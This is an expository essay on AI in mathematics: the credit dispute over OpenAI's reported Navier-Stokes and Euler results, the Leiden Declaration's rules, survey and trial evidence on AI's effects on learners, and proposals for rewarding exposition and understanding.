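Buckmaster published his and Alpöge's results just before midnight on 7 September and apologised that one of the three papers was "AI slop". OpenAI made its announcement about twelve hours later. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that all the text the agents wrote would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes part comes to about $6.5 million. The proof took little human time, but few universities could have paid for the computing.

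Buckmaster complains about both the source of the ideas and OpenAI's behavior. He and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He says he asked again about training and got no answer. By his account, OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish, or to let him write the paper on its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports his further allegation that when he threatened to make their exchanges public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

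OpenAI acknowledges that the two mathematicians were the first to get the Euler result that uses a force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and it doesn't intend to claim the prize. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Live Science, it later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period includes the August breakthrough, but not the earlier part of the project.

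The two sides also describe the proofs differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches appeared different. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's. The similarity doesn't show that anything leaked, because both teams could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that no evidence proves the model was trained on the private drafts. But outsiders can't settle the question because they can't examine the training data.

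Nobody disputes that a rumour started OpenAI's effort. Willison compares this with computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can now be enough for someone to set AI agents to find it. A rumour that a problem has a solution is valuable in mathematics too, but the usual rules of credit don't cover it. If researchers conclude that talking about unfinished work invites a company to finish it first, they will probably talk less. Specialists pass on much of what they know in conversation, so more than credit would be lost. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI labs for putting speed ahead of checking, attribution and passing on understanding.

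OpenAI's result also drew a mathematical objection. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) explains that Clay's official wording allows a solution to use an outside force, but most experts wanted to know what a fluid does without one. On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not.

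Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a solution to that main problem on 20 November, with a Lean proof and heavy use of AI. Matei Coiculescu joined them for a separate proof that the Euler equations can blow up without a force, a result OpenAI had also reported in September. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the new results by how well people have digested them. The Euler paper comes first, because people can read it. The Navier–Stokes paper is technically readable and its strategy is clear. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller scales, and a rigorous argument shows that an exact solution lies nearby. Tao thinks the paper still needs a proper write-up. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced the same day, comes last.

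The Clay Mathematics Institute now has to decide who deserves how much credit for the work on Navier-Stokes. In its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), from September, it said only that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was deliberately unhurried. Its rules give it more freedom than most prize committees have. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the rule that Clay may recognise earlier published insights on which a solution crucially depends, and may recommend a share of the award for their author. The user imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) confirms that it wants understanding as well as correctness, so a jury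 could reward the people whose ideas others understood and used, as well as whoever finished first.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had tried to agree on rules three months before the dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), dated 2 June, grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025. Its sixteen-member working group included Barany and Martin, whose studies of a seminar and of MathOverflow show how much mathematicians learn outside published papers.

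The group starts from five values. Proofs should give certainty and also show why a result is true. Results should have particular authors, who take credit and responsibility for them. In principle, anyone should be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. They should also choose their own questions, because research builds a community's understanding and judgement as well as a body of results. The group thinks AI threatens all five values, and that students and early-career mathematicians are most at risk.

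The main rules for individuals follow from these values:

- Include a section in each paper that discloses the tools and computing resources used.
- Take full responsibility, as a human author, for the correctness of the argument and for the citations.
- Do not give credit or authorship to an automated system.
- Make an active effort to find the work on which a machine's answer relies, and if this isn't possible, say so in the paper.

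The group also wants professional societies to insist on peer-reviewed publication, which a press release can't replace, and to consider requiring a human description of the central arguments in machine-found proofs. It wants companies to get authors' consent before training models on their work. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

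The Navier–Stokes dispute exposed gaps in the rules. The attribution rule depends on authors being able to trace where an idea came from, or at least knowing when they can't. A company that trains on anonymised data may not know. The authorship rule excludes machines but doesn't determine which people should be listed. The researchers who launched 10,000 agents could take the credit for a proof none of them found, while Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa would get only a citation. The group also has no power over companies, and admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in companies' decisions.

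The group suggests that preserving mathematicians' values may be worth some delay in getting results. Juhász would ask what the public loses in the meantime, as he did with his imaginary cancer researchers. Bessis's argument raises a problem with the second value, that authors take credit for discoveries, because it comes close to the custom he thinks has left mathematics exposed. The group wants to protect understanding, but its rules mostly cover who may claim a theorem and offer little to someone who explains one.

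### What happens to beginners

*What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, distinguishes the threat to mathematicians' jobs from the threat to the purpose of mathematics. AI might reduce the number of posts while making precise, sceptical reasoning more necessary, or it might leave the posts in place while the people in them stop doing the work that mattered.

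Beginners already expect the first. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff at MIT, reported in October 2026 on a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Anxious people may have been more likely to reply, so the true share could be lower. But almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, and all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

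The second threat, to training, is harder to measure. A doctoral student usually learns by spending months on a problem that a supervisor thinks is within reach, and AI systems can now solve many problems of that kind. A student who takes the answer from an AI system may miss the training. Pavel Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, advises beginners to use AI to learn more mathematics, and to "keep abreast of the math" in anything they discuss with it.

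Randomised trials with schoolchildren suggest that this advice matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. On a later exam that everyone took without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The hints removed most of this harm, but students who received them did no better on the exam than those who had practised without AI.

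A smaller trial had a more encouraging result. In 2025, the LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi tested an AI tutor with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message before it was sent, and approved about three quarters with little or no editing. Pupils who had this help then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone, a modest difference in a small group. In both trials, pupils seem to have learned more from AI when it made them do part of the work.

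Neither trial is much evidence about doctoral students, who choose their own questions and work on them for years. The effect on them could be smaller because they know more and want to understand, or larger because research skills are tacit and students may not notice that they are failing to acquire them. A fair test would be to give some students free use of AI on a first research problem and others a version that gives hints, then ask both groups to start a second problem alone.

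### What to reward instead

| Proposal | What it would reward | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for exposition | Making a result usable by others | Publishing fluent AI text that the author can't defend |
| Oral examination | Being able to motivate, adapt and defend a proof | Rehearsing likely questions or picking friendly examiners |
| Subtracting what AI can reproduce | Ideas that a machine doesn't supply | Comparing the work with a weak model or a poor prompt |
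| A limit on submissions | Choosing one's best work | Merging papers, or taking turns with co-authors to submit |

The last of these is already in force. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post their papers, limited each submitter to two a month and called this a stopgap. Monthly submissions in all fields had doubled in two years to 40,363, and in October they rose again to 42,152. The limit can stop one person from flooding the site, but not many people who each post one or two papers a month. It also doesn't apply to results that a company posts on its own website.

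Crediting authors only for what AI cannot reproduce is less objective than it sounds. If a committee gave a current model the statement of a theorem and credited the author only for what the model could not prove, Bessis's favourite definitions would earn no credit, because they made the theorem easy. To credit them, the committee would have to start the model from the state of the field before anyone had thought of the definitions, and it is hard to say what that state was. The model may also have trained on the paper itself, in which case it would reproduce an original idea and the author would lose credit for it. Even a fair result would soon be out of date, since next year's model will reproduce more.

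Giving credit for exposition fits Tao's wish to honour the people who digest proofs, and Thurston's experience suggests that it could keep a field alive. But now that AI can help write a good explanation, the explanation no longer shows that its author understands the result. A committee could instead judge it by its effect on readers, asking whether they used the method, found a simpler proof, or could answer the kinds of question that Mejía-Ramos and colleagues designed. An author who had help from AI would still earn credit if the explanation worked for readers.

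An oral examination tests the author directly, with the kinds of question that show what a student understands. Candidates could rehearse with AI, though unexpected variations would make this harder. Oral examinations also favour confident speakers and take time. One hour with two examiners for each paper posted on arXiv in October would have taken more than 84,000 person-hours, so the method makes more sense for theses, appointments and major prizes. Most universities already examine doctoral candidates this way and could begin by asking them harder questions.
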